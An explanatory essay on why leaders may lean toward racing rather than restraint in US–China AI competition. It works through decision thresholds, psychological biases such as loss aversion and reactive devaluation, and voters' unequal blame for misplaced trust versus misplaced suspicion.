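# Hawkish Bias and Unequal Blame in Leaders' Choices About AI Competition

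## What two mistakes can a leader make about an AI rival?

Hawkish bias is a systematic error in judgment that makes the tougher choice in a conflict look better than the evidence warrants. Blame asymmetry is the tendency for a leader to suffer more politically for trusting a rival that cheats than for starting a needless contest, even when the two mistakes do the country equal harm. Together they support the argument that the governments of the United States and China are more inclined to race each other on artificial intelligence (AI) than their interests justify, because of how people judge rivals and how publics judge leaders. But suspicion may be right, since a government that relies on a rival's word about a powerful technology can lose a great deal.

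The United States and China now compete in AI while discussing its dangers. In September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue and a channel for warnings about serious incidents, although President Donald Trump had said that the main thing in the AI race was beating China, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

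### One draft agreement, two ways to be wrong

Suppose a leader has a draft agreement that would stop both countries from training AI systems more capable than today's best. Developers train a model by running data through very large numbers of specialised chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such a pause, starts from Plan A, a detailed proposal by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause in 2035 when systems match top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its chips and data centres, inspectors count and audit them, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

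The leader does not know whether the rival will keep the agreement or sign it and train in secret. Racing against a rival that would have kept the agreement is misplaced suspicion, and signing with a rival that cheats is misplaced trust. Both terms come from Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), a textbook chapter on why states that want only safety still end up in arms races. They divide the leader's problem into a dilemma of interpretation (what the other side intends) and a dilemma of response (whether to deter or reassure). Their example is the British government of the mid-1930s, which was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confronting Germany might inflame German nationalism, but accepting its rearmament might let it gain an advantage. Booth and Wheeler write that misplaced suspicion risks creating hostility that neither side intended, while misplaced trust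 risks exposing a country to coercion.

Better spying would help the leader but would not remove the problem. Booth and Wheeler point out that weapons are ambiguous, since a shield can be used in attack as well as defence, and that no government can fully know the minds of another. AI chips are ambiguous too. In Gan's model, the same chips can serve customers, make models safer or train stronger ones, so an inspector who has counted them still has to find out how they are being used.

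Advisers tend to respond to this uncertainty in opposite ways. A hawk favours pressure and doubts the rival's good faith, while a dove favours negotiation and concession. Either may be right about a given rival. *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 magazine article by Kahneman and Renshon, describes hawks in more military terms, as people drawn to coercive action and more willing to use force. In AI competition, hawks mostly rely on export controls and faster development.

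Restraint here means any agreed limit on developing, testing or using advanced AI, from a promise to warn the other side of incidents to a pause like Plan A. An AI race is a contest in which countries or companies hurry to build more capable systems before their rivals do, and accept risks they would otherwise avoid. Many people in Washington mean something stronger by the term, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology scholar at the Asia Society whom Lindsay interviewed in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. They believe that the first country to build AI as clever as an average person will let it improve itself until it gives that country a decisive advantage over everyone else. Graylin thinks this is false. He argues that Chinese policy aims mainly to spread good-enough AI through industry, and that Chinese regulators already check models before release. A country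 with those priorities would give up little by accepting a limit, so if Graylin is right about Beijing, misplaced suspicion is the likelier mistake for Washington. This is only one reading, though, and he concedes that one or two Chinese laboratories may think as the Americans do.

### When restraint is the better bet

A leader can mistakenly accept a limit that the rival then breaks, or race a rival that would have complied. Let C be the national loss from the first mistake, R the national loss from the second, and q the probability that the rival cheats. How sure of the rival the leader must be before signing depends on C and R. Each loss is measured against the best choice for that kind of rival. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 90 points to the nation, an open race 50, and a limit that the rival secretly breaks −10. If the rival would comply, racing instead of signing loses 90 − 50 points,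 so R is 40. If the rival would cheat, signing instead of racing loses 50 − (−10) points, so C is 60. Neither figure includes the harm from a race when no agreement could have held, because the leader could not have prevented it.

| | Rival would comply | Rival would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Leader accepts the limit | 0 | C = 60 (misplaced trust) |
| Leader races | R = 40 (misplaced suspicion) | 0 |

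On average, accepting the limit costs qC and racing costs (1 − q)R. Accepting is better when qC is smaller than (1 − q)R, which rearranges to

q < R / (C + R).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of cheating above which racing is the better choice. With C = 60 and R = 40, it is 40/100, or 40%. A leader who thinks the chance of cheating is 30% expects to lose 18 points by signing and 28 by racing, and so should sign. At 50%, the expected losses are 30 and 20, so the leader should race. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real country.

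At q = 45% the leader should race, even though the rival is more likely to comply than to cheat. In a hundred such decisions, the leader would race against about 55 rivals that would have kept their word, and each decision would still have been sensible. A long record of misplaced suspicion is therefore weak evidence of hawkish bias on its own. Showing bias requires evidence that leaders overstate q or C, understate R, or weigh something other than the national loss, such as the blame that will fall on them personally.

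Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Taken literally, this advice sets the rule's threshold at zero, which is justified only if R is negligible beside C, meaning that a needless race does almost no harm. That is a strange assumption about a technology that might itself cause a catastrophe.

A leader who tries hard to avoid one mistake will make the other more often. *Malcolm Gladwell on Competing Security Models* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Gladwell, a journalist, on two eras of British intelligence. The earlier service leaned toward trust and vouched for its own sort of people, which let Kim Philby, Burgess and Maclean work as Soviet agents. A later school, which Gladwell names after Wright, leaned toward suspicion and did harm of its own. Only better evidence about who is loyal reduces both mistakes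 at once.

### Where the numbers would come from

People who accept the rule can still disagree about every quantity in it. For the country in front, C depends on how quickly a rival could overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American progress, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. A slower leader gives its followers less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than many people expect, though it considers partial slowdowns and delayed releases rather than a full stop.

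Gan's model initially supports the same conclusion. A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted completely, because the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, and after two years the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months. The longer a pause lasted, the more a leader would lose by misplacing trust, and the lower the threshold would be. These figures come from a scenario with assumed inputs, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact number of months.

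R is, if anything, harder to estimate. Gan's baseline uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and also runs the model at 25%. A leader who believes the 75% figure will consider R enormous, while one who regards AI as an ordinary industry will count little in R beyond wasted money. If C stays at 60 and R drops from 40 to 10, the threshold drops from 40% to about 14%. Two advisers who agree completely about China can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about the technology.

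The probability of cheating is partly a matter of the rival's character and partly of what cheating would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, derives the point at which a country does better to keep a moratorium on superintelligence than to race while the other side stands still. Let a safe victory count as 1, defeat as 1 − W and a catastrophe as −D. The country keeps the moratorium if

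D ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L / p − 1,

where L is its chance of losing when both sides behave alike, p is the chance that a victory won by racing ends in catastrophe, and B measures how far racing alone improves its odds of winning. Take W = 1, let racing alone double the odds (which makes the bracket one half), and set p at 10%. A frontrunner with a 40% chance of losing keeps the moratorium if D is at least 1, so a catastrophe must be at least as bad as victory is good. A laggard with a 60% chance of losing needs a D of 2. These inputs are again only illustrative, but the ordering is general: when the stakes and risks are the same for both, the country behind has the stronger motive to break out. An American president who thinks a Chinese government likelier to cheat than the reverse need not be prejudiced.

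If p doubles to 20%, the laggard's figure falls to 0.5 and the frontrunner's to zero, so a shared belief in the danger makes cheating less attractive to both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using hardware to enforce agreements, concludes that the most stable treaty gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning, and that a larger cut in the risk of catastrophe also helps keep the parties from leaving. On this view, negotiators can lower q.

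Leaders can also raise q, and the rule is weakest here because it treats q as a fixed fact about the rival. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security paradox" for a situation in which states that seek only their own safety provoke each other until all are less safe. A rival that would have complied sees the other side racing, races in turn, and then looks as if it had meant to cheat all along. In Gan's game, too, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even where an agreement would benefit both countries.

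### The argument as a chain

The argument that leaders misjudge this choice begins with psychology. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, asked readers to imagine a national leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. They argued that, by the standard of a hypothetical objective observer, known errors of judgment make the hawk's arguments "more persuasive than they deserve to be". They did not claim that all suspicion is biased, and they admitted that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any single decision. They offered their list of biases as hypotheses for historians to check.

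A leader who wrongly trusts a rival ends up with a broken treaty and a rival caught cheating, while a leader who wrongly suspects one ends up in a race, with no sign that an agreement would have held. According to this argument, the public therefore blames leaders more for misplaced trust than for misplaced suspicion, and leaders expect this and protect themselves, which tilts their AI policy toward racing.

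| Link in the argument | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Minds lean toward suspicion | Which habits of mind push leaders toward the tougher choice? Is the lean a bias, or a sensible response to the stakes? |
| Misplaced trust is more visible and draws more blame | Why do people blame a leader more for trusting a cheat than for fuelling a race? Whom did they blame when governments overrated or underrated their rivals? Do voters punish leaders who make agreements with an enemy? |
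| Leaders anticipate the blame | What do voters want on AI and China? Do advisers, legislators and companies push leaders harder than voters do? |
| AI policy tilts toward racing | Does fear of looking naive explain what Washington and Beijing have done? |

Verification, in which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, might protect a leader who signs one. Institutions might correct a one-sided error. Whether these remedies would work matters most if the links hold.

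The links do not all depend on one another. A leader with perfectly calibrated beliefs about China might still race for fear of the voters, and a leader who faces no election might race because of a distorted picture of the rival. The argument from blame could therefore survive if the psychological evidence for bias turned out to be poor, and vice versa. Both arguments need the last link, which is the hardest to establish because a government can adopt exactly the same policy out of bias or for good reasons.

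## Which habits of mind push leaders toward the tougher choice?

Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel Prize in economics, and Renshon, a political scientist, were listing the errors of judgment that psychologists had documented over 40 years when they happened to notice that every error on the list favored hawks. They published the observation in 2007, in a passage that Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* reproduces. They expanded it in 2009 into a chapter on seven biases and revised the chapter in 2017. They define a bias as an error that is more likely in one direction than the other. For example, far more drivers overrate their skill than underrate it.

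The seven biases distort different parts of the threshold rule: the chance that the rival cheats (q), the cost of being cheated (C) or the cost of a needless race (R).

### Explaining what the rival does

The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character while neglecting their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers really believed. They told some participants that the writers had chosen their side and others that the writers had been assigned one. Even participants who knew that the writers had no choice took the essays as evidence of the writers' opinions.

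Knowing about the error does not stop people from making it. Students who had learned about it still made it, and in another experiment that Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives in a computer game were more likely to suspect their partners. Renshon told Hodder in *Willing to War* (2007) that one attempt to make people more aware of the error had made it more pronounced.

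The error is more damaging between enemies. People attribute a disliked person's bad acts to character and good acts to circumstance. Interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria showed the same pattern. If a Chinese laboratory rushes out a powerful model, an American adviser prone to this error will see a drive for dominance. If the laboratory holds the model back, the adviser will see a shortage of chips. Either reading may be correct in a given case, but an adviser who always reads the evidence this way may raise their estimate of q and will never lower it.

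The illusion of transparency is people's tendency to overestimate how easily others can see their feelings and intentions. Because of it, a government that means no harm sees little need to say so. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of the American drive toward the Yalu River, on China's border, in the Korean War. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the Chinese could not have doubted the peaceful intentions of the United Nations forces toward them. But China had warned that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel, and it sent almost 800,000 soldiers, who pushed the Americans back beyond Seoul. A government that restricts chip exports for what it considers defensive reasons can make Acheson's mistake. This raises the other side's estimate of q, which contributes to the security paradox that Booth and Wheeler describe.

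### Confidence in winning

Most people think they are better than average at most things. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated their teaching above the average at their own institution. Entrepreneurs starting small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, although about a third of such businesses succeed. People also exaggerate their control over events, so each side in a contest thinks the result depends mostly on its own efforts.

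Kahneman and Renshon argue that wars generally start when the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100%. An AI race can begin the same way. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 70% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, at least one of them is wrong, and both see less reason to settle. Each will also set R too low, because a race it expects to win seems like a minor consequence of misjudging a rival.

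The best direct evidence linking overconfidence to aggression comes from a war game that Johnson, McDermott and others ran with paid players from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before the game, players ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. The effect was statistically significant only among men. Culture may also matter. One study found Japanese participants much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so Chinese and American leaders may not share this bias to the same degree.

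Overconfidence can also push leaders toward an agreement instead of racing. Kahneman and Renshon concede that people can be too optimistic about reaching a peaceful settlement. A leader who is too confident the country could recover quickly from a broken agreement will underestimate C, which makes signing look safer than it is.

### What it costs to give up a lead

In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain how people choose between risks. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually their present position, and that they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. Most people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. In the best-known demonstration, researchers gave coffee mugs to half of a class and asked what price they would sell them for. They asked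 the other students how much money they would take instead of a mug. Owners wanted $7.12 on average, and the others wanted $3.50.

In the version that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the felt value v of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional dollar matter a little less than the one before. The multiplier, usually written λ, measures loss aversion, and a λ of 1 would mean no aversion.

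In the draft agreement's illustrative pay-offs, mutual restraint is worth 90 points, an open race 50, and a limit that the rival secretly breaks −10. A president whose country leads in AI treats the present race as the reference point. If the rival complies, signing brings a gain of 40, with a felt value of 25.7. If the rival cheats and takes the lead, signing brings a loss of 60, with a felt value of −82.6. If q is the chance of cheating, signing feels better than racing only if (1 − q) × 25.7 is greater than q × 82.6, so q must be below about 24%. Signing serves the national interest whenever q is below 40%. A president who thinks the chance of cheating is 30% will therefore race, even though signing has the better expected outcome for the country.

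This example leaves out a second part of prospect theory, that people give small probabilities too much weight. Including it would lower the threshold further.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. If the same agreement is already in force, the president measures gains and losses from 90. Leaving then means a sure loss of 40, while staying risks a loss of 100 if the rival is cheating. With the same formula, staying feels better as long as q is below about 45%. λ drops out because both options are now losses. Loss aversion discourages entering a new agreement, but not staying in one that a country has come to regard as normal.

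Kahneman and Renshon apply loss aversion to disarmament. A country feels the loss of a tenth of its own arsenal more than the benefit of an equal cut in its adversary's, so an even bargain seems unfair to both sides. Concessions are even harder when they mean trusting someone who might betray that trust. But people are less attached to things they hold in order to trade, such as a shopkeeper's stock. On this reasoning, a government that sees its chip controls as something to bargain with should give them up more easily than one that sees its AI lead as part of the nation's standing.

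The country that is behind faces a different temptation, which is to gamble rather than accept a certain loss. Given a choice between losing $900 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble. A government that thinks a pause would leave it permanently in second place may likewise prefer to race, even at poor odds. Kahneman and Renshon add that people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly. After one country overtakes another, the country now ahead soon counts the lead as its own, while the other still judges its position against the lead it used to have, so any settlement looks like a loss to both.

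In a related error, the pseudo-certainty effect, people treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if they reach a later stage. Tversky and Kahneman offered people a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Those who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. The sure $30 was chosen by 74%. When the researchers offered the same odds in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the $45 option.

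Kahneman and Renshon find the same mistake in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the late 1970s. Israeli hawks correctly argued that the territory would be invaluable in a war, but they gave too little weight to whether returning it would make war less likely. The corresponding argument on AI is that the United States will need every month of its lead if China breaks out of an agreement. That may also be true, but it leaves out how likely a breakout is and whether the agreement changes the odds. Kahneman and Renshon treat the decades of peace between Israel and Egypt as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong, though one good outcome cannot show how large the risk was beforehand.

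### How large is loss aversion?

Economists and psychologists still argue over how strong loss aversion is and how widely it applies. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, λ, reported in 150 articles between 1992 and 2017. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies' designs substantially affected the estimates.

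That is slightly below the original 2.25, but other reviews have found even lower values. According to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), a 2014 review of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and a 2018 review of 17 lottery studies put it at 1.31. In the example of the president whose country leads, these estimates give the following thresholds.

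| Estimate of λ | Source of the estimate | Chance of cheating above which the president races |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 24% |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | 26% |
| 1.73 | Brand choice, higher estimate | 29% |
| 1.49 | Brand choice, lower estimate | 32% |
| 1.31 | Lotteries | 35% |
| 1 | No loss aversion | 41% |

Loss aversion pushes the president in the same direction under every estimate, but the size of the effect varies a good deal. It cuts the threshold by two-fifths at 2.25 and by only about a seventh at 1.31.

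It is unclear whether any of these figures applies to national leaders. Loss aversion also fades with practice in at least one market, since people who often traded sports memorabilia showed little of it, even for items they had bought for themselves. Leaders bargain constantly, which might make them somewhat less loss-averse too, but no leader has had much practice at giving up an AI lead. Kahneman and Renshon think it "simply unreasonable" to expect a theory about gambles for money to predict decisions on war and peace.

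### An enemy's proposal

Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The evidence is closely relevant to arms control because it comes from people judging real peace terms during an ongoing conflict. In the first of three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) gave Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. They told some readers that it came from their own government and others that it came from the Palestinians. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated the same plan less favourably.

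In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. The researchers also found the effect within Israeli politics. Jewish hawks thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was bad for Jews and good for Arabs, while Israeli Arabs thought the reverse. Jewish doves did not share the hawks' view. The third study examined whether people read the same terms differently depending on who had proposed them, which might explain the effect. These experiments are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size, and they show that a leader's domestic opponents can be as dismissive as foreign ones.

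People can also judge a concession differently once the other side responds to it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews' opinion of a compromise that Israel had offered depended on whether the news report they read described the Palestinians as accepting or rejecting it.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* notes that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, the other side's enthusiasm for it is useful information. An American official who knows little about auditing data centres has good reason to wonder why Beijing likes a particular inspection scheme. But experts could examine the scheme itself, and the more they learned, the less its author's identity should count. The bias is to keep discounting the terms after that. It lowers the value a leader places on the agreement, which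 affects R, because a leader who thinks little of an agreement will not regret missing it.

### Would a different list favour doves?

Matthew Continetti, a conservative journalist, replied to the 2007 article that doves show these biases as often as hawks do. He argued that doves take docility at face value, just as hawks do with hostility. Opinio Juris reports his exchange with Matthew Yglesias, a liberal journalist who sided with Kahneman and Renshon, arguing that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side. Yglesias's evidence is weak because it counts only the wars and leaves out the times a government kept the peace when it should not have.

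The original claim is about the leader who listens to the advisers, not the advisers, so Continetti's point does not refute it. But it raises the question of whether the same errors could make the dove more convincing. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* (Bet On It) that Kahneman and Renshon should have asked this about each bias. The table below tries to do so for a choice about AI. The right-hand column is mostly reasoning from the definitions, and experiments have tested little of it.

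| Bias | How it could help the hawk | How it could help the dove |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The race looks easy to win | A broken agreement looks easy to recover from |
| Attribution error | A rival's hostile acts seem to reveal its character | A trusted partner's good conduct seems to reveal its character |
| Illusion of transparency | The leader sees no need to reassure the rival | The leader sees no need to warn the rival |
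| Loss aversion | A new limit feels like giving something up | Leaving an old agreement feels like giving something up |
| Risk-seeking in losses | The country behind gambles on catching up | A country facing a ruinous race gambles on a doubtful agreement |
| Pseudo-certainty | The leader plans as if the agreement will fail | The leader plans as if the agreement will hold |
| Reactive devaluation | An enemy's offer looks worse than it is | One's own side's offer looks better than it is |

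Most of the biases can push leaders toward or away from the tougher choice, usually depending on the starting position. The middle column better describes governments that already distrust each other and have no agreement to lose, as is the case with the United States and China on AI. Kahneman and Renshon's evidence gives little reason to expect hawkish errors from two allies with a long-standing treaty.

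Two other errors, wishful thinking and status quo bias, can also help doves. Kahneman and Renshon cite evidence that people's predictions follow their hopes, so a leader who badly wants an agreement may underrate q. They also acknowledge that many politicians in the 1930s excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles, when more of them should have blamed his character. Status quo bias is a preference for whatever arrangement already exists. For example, when Harvard added new health plans, employees who already had a plan tended to keep it, while new staff chose more freely. This bias favours doves when the status quo is peace or a treaty, but in AI the status quo is a race, so it currently favours hawks.

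Kahneman and Renshon's list may also leave out biases that would strengthen their case. Caplan noted that they never mention social desirability bias, the tendency to favour whatever sounds admirable. For example, "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than a warning that the other side may have reasonable grievances.

Robin Hanson, another economist, raised a different doubt in Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, arguing that overconfidence may signal ability and so may serve a country's selfish interests even though it distorts the truth. A later commenter on the same page replied that bias is about accuracy, and that a useful error is still an error. The reply seems right but incomplete for a leader deciding on an AI agreement. A government may gain by looking confident to a rival, but it still needs an accurate private estimate of its chances to know whether the agreement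 is worth signing.

Kahneman and Renshon made their claim more modest as they developed it. In 2007 Renshon told Hodder that biases were not the main explanation for decisions to go to war, and that beliefs, ideology and material limits were also very important. In 2009 Kahneman and Renshon called the pattern a chance observation for which they had found "no deep reason", and said it had exceptions.

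### Do leaders and their advisers think like everyone else?

Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers who were not in any conflict. Leaders might do better because they have more experience or take advice, but experience does not always help. Professional financial analysts making forecasts in their own field were as overconfident as students, although the memorabilia traders did learn to avoid one error. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) ran decision experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone as ordinary citizens to common errors, including sticking with a failing course after spending heavily on it.

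Advice was the more promising remedy, because a group might cancel out its members' individual mistakes. Political scientists call the difficulty of moving from individual minds to collective decisions the aggregation problem, and some have used it to argue that psychology can explain little about what states do. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct their members' biases in three large experiments, which compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups. The biases were reactive devaluation, risk-seeking in losses, and the intentionality bias, a tendency to see another's harmful acts as deliberate. Some groups were horizontal, with equal members, and others were hierarchical.

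The groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals were, and neither structure reduced the errors significantly. Diverse groups showed a similar degree of bias and were marginally more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are a panacea. Joshua Kertzer, another researcher, applied the findings to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was going worse than President Vladimir Putin had expected. He thought discussion among advisers was unlikely to curb the appetite for risk that comes with losing.

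These results answer the objection about aggregation better than the one about expertise. Biases that all point the same way do not cancel out in a group, whether it is a cabinet or a set of volunteers. But a cabinet also contains people who have spent years studying the rival and who will have to defend the decision in public if the rival cheats. The experiments reproduced neither condition. Expertise might correct an adviser's picture of the rival, while the fear of having to explain a broken agreement could make the same adviser more cautious about signing one.

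## Why is being cheated blamed more than fuelling a race?

An adviser or president who fears having to explain a broken agreement may judge the risk of cheating correctly and still favour racing, because being cheated could end their career and a needless race probably would not.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. This resembles loss aversion, but in the voters who judge the leader. When a rival cheats, the country loses part of a lead it already had, whereas a needless race denies it a safer world it never had. Voters with this bias will punish a leader more for being cheated than for racing needlessly, even when the two mistakes do equal harm.

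Weaver named several strategies for avoiding blame, including limiting the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. A president could use any of them on AI without believing that racing is the right policy. The president could decline to open talks on limits, blame Beijing for the lack of an agreement, leave safety to the companies, or join the critics of a deal once it became unpopular.

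### Adding blame to the threshold

On national losses alone, signing is better when q, the chance of cheating, is below R/(C + R). Now suppose that the public blames the leader for only a share of each loss. Call the share a for misplaced trust and b for misplaced suspicion. The leader's expected blame is then aqC for signing and b(1 − q)R for racing. A leader who cares only about blame signs when aqC is smaller than b(1 − q)R, which rearranges to

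q < bR / (aC + bR).

In the draft agreement, C was 60 and R was 40, so the national threshold was 40%. If the public blames the leader for 90% of the damage from a broken agreement and 30% of the damage from a needless race, then aC is 54 and bR is 12, and the leader's threshold is 12/66, or about 18%. At a 30% chance of cheating, signing is better for the country, but racing is better for the leader.

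| Choice when q = 30% | Expected national loss | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 18 | 16.2 |
| Race | 28 | 8.4 |

When q is between 18% and 40%, restraint would help the country but hurt the leader. At 30%, a leader who chooses whatever minimizes their own blame leaves the country 10 points worse off on average.

The values of a and b affect the threshold only through their ratio. If the public blames the leader for a tenth of every loss, whichever mistake caused it, the threshold stays at 40%. If it blames misplaced trust twice as heavily as misplaced suspicion, the threshold falls to 25%, and if five times as heavily, to about 12%.

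Most leaders presumably care about the country as well as their own position. A leader who gives the two equal weight behaves as if a were 0.95 and b were 0.65, halfway between the blame shares and 1. This leader's threshold is about 31%, closer to the national figure but still below it. The blame shares of 0.9 and 0.3 are only illustrative, so the argument depends on whether there are good reasons to expect a to be larger than b.

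### A signature and a date

If a leader signs an agreement and the rival cheats, critics can point to the clause it broke and replay the speech in which the leader defended the deal. There is no such record of what a refused agreement would have brought, so to blame a leader for racing needlessly, voters would have to know that the rival would have complied.

In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled an executive who wants re-election, has better information than the public, and may face voters before the results of a policy are known. This executive is tempted to pander, which means choosing a popular policy while knowing it is wrong. Whether the executive does so depends on the executive's competence, the strength of the challenger, and how likely voters are to see the results before the election. Under some conditions, choosing an unpopular policy that serves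 the public improves the chance of re-election.

Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, illustrates the idea with Earl Warren, the governor of California. In 1950 Warren faced a difficult re-election fight against an opponent who campaigned on alleged Communist influence in the state. Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party. Only seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff, and according to Shotts his later writings show that he knew the law was likely to be ineffective. Polls showed that the public was frightened and favoured anti-Communist legislation.

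In later work, Shotts and Scott Ashworth found that voters in their model apply an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters re-elect a leader who made a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

The strength of this incentive depends on p, the leader's private estimate that the unpopular policy is right, and u, the chance that voters find out before the election. A leader who chooses the popular policy loses office only if it is wrong and voters find out, so the chance of staying in office is 1 − pu. A leader who chooses the unpopular policy stays only if it is right and voters find out, which has probability pu. The unpopular policy therefore gives the leader a better chance of staying in office only if pu is greater than one half. Even if the leader is 90% sure that the unpopular policy is right, this requires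 at least a 56% chance that voters find out in time.

Suppose that racing is popular and signing is unpopular. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival would comply, s the chance that voters can see that an agreement worked, and n the chance that they learn a race was needless. Signing is the safer way to stay in office only if p(s + n) is greater than 1. If a refused agreement leaves no evidence, n is zero, and the condition can't be met because neither p nor s can exceed 1. Signing is then never safer, however sure the leader is that the rival would comply.

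That result depends on the strong assumptions that the leader cares only about re-election and that voters strictly follow the burden-of-proof rule. A leader far ahead of a weak challenger can make an unpopular choice and still win, and one who cannot run again has less reason to avoid it. The result also requires racing to be the popular choice, which opinion polls can test. If voters wanted an agreement, the same rule would protect a leader who signed one until events proved the decision wrong. Better information about the rival's compliance would also help, by raising s.

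Better news coverage would help less reliably. Ashworth and Shotts found that an informative and unbiased press usually makes pandering less likely, because voters are more likely to learn which policy was right. But even an unbiased press makes mistakes, so a leader may abandon an unpopular policy they believe in for fear that commentators will wrongly condemn it. This worry seems realistic for a pause in AI development, since few journalists could judge whether unusual activity in a Chinese data centre was a violation.

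### How racing creates its own excuse

If a leader refused a bargain and the rival still showed restraint, voters could see that the refusal was a mistake. Racing makes this less likely because it can provoke the rival into racing too, and voters then have little evidence to tell whether the rival was provoked or always meant to cheat.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival would have cheated, and that such a rival always races. Suppose also that a rival that would have complied races 80% of the time if the leader does. If the leader races, voters have a 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8), or 86%, chance of seeing the rival race. The rival would have cheated in only 0.3/0.86, or 35%, of those cases. A careful voter who sees the rival race should therefore raise their estimate of bad faith only from 30% to 35%.

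Voters who make the fundamental attribution error will raise it much further, because they overlook their own government's part in the rival's conduct. In this example, the rival visibly holds back in only one in five cases where racing was a mistake. If voters blamed the leader fully in those cases and not at all in the others, b would be 0.2.

The 80% is an assumption, and how strongly China responds to American policy is disputed. If Chinese laboratories would build the same models at the same speed whatever Washington did, American racing would provoke no response and this mechanism would not operate.

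Research on individuals gives some support for the first step, in which fear of exploitation produces defensive behaviour. *Taking Back Control* (Buchholz, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2023) notes that "victim-sensitive" people, who are especially afraid of being exploited, often act selfishly to protect themselves when they are unsure of others, before anyone has wronged them. This can prevent cooperation, and the missed cooperation leaves no trace either. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu said in Popular Science's *The sucker's dilemma* that cooperation tends to grow as each side responds to the other's trust, but that people who are too afraid of being suckers may never make the first move.

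### Signing is an act, and racing is the default

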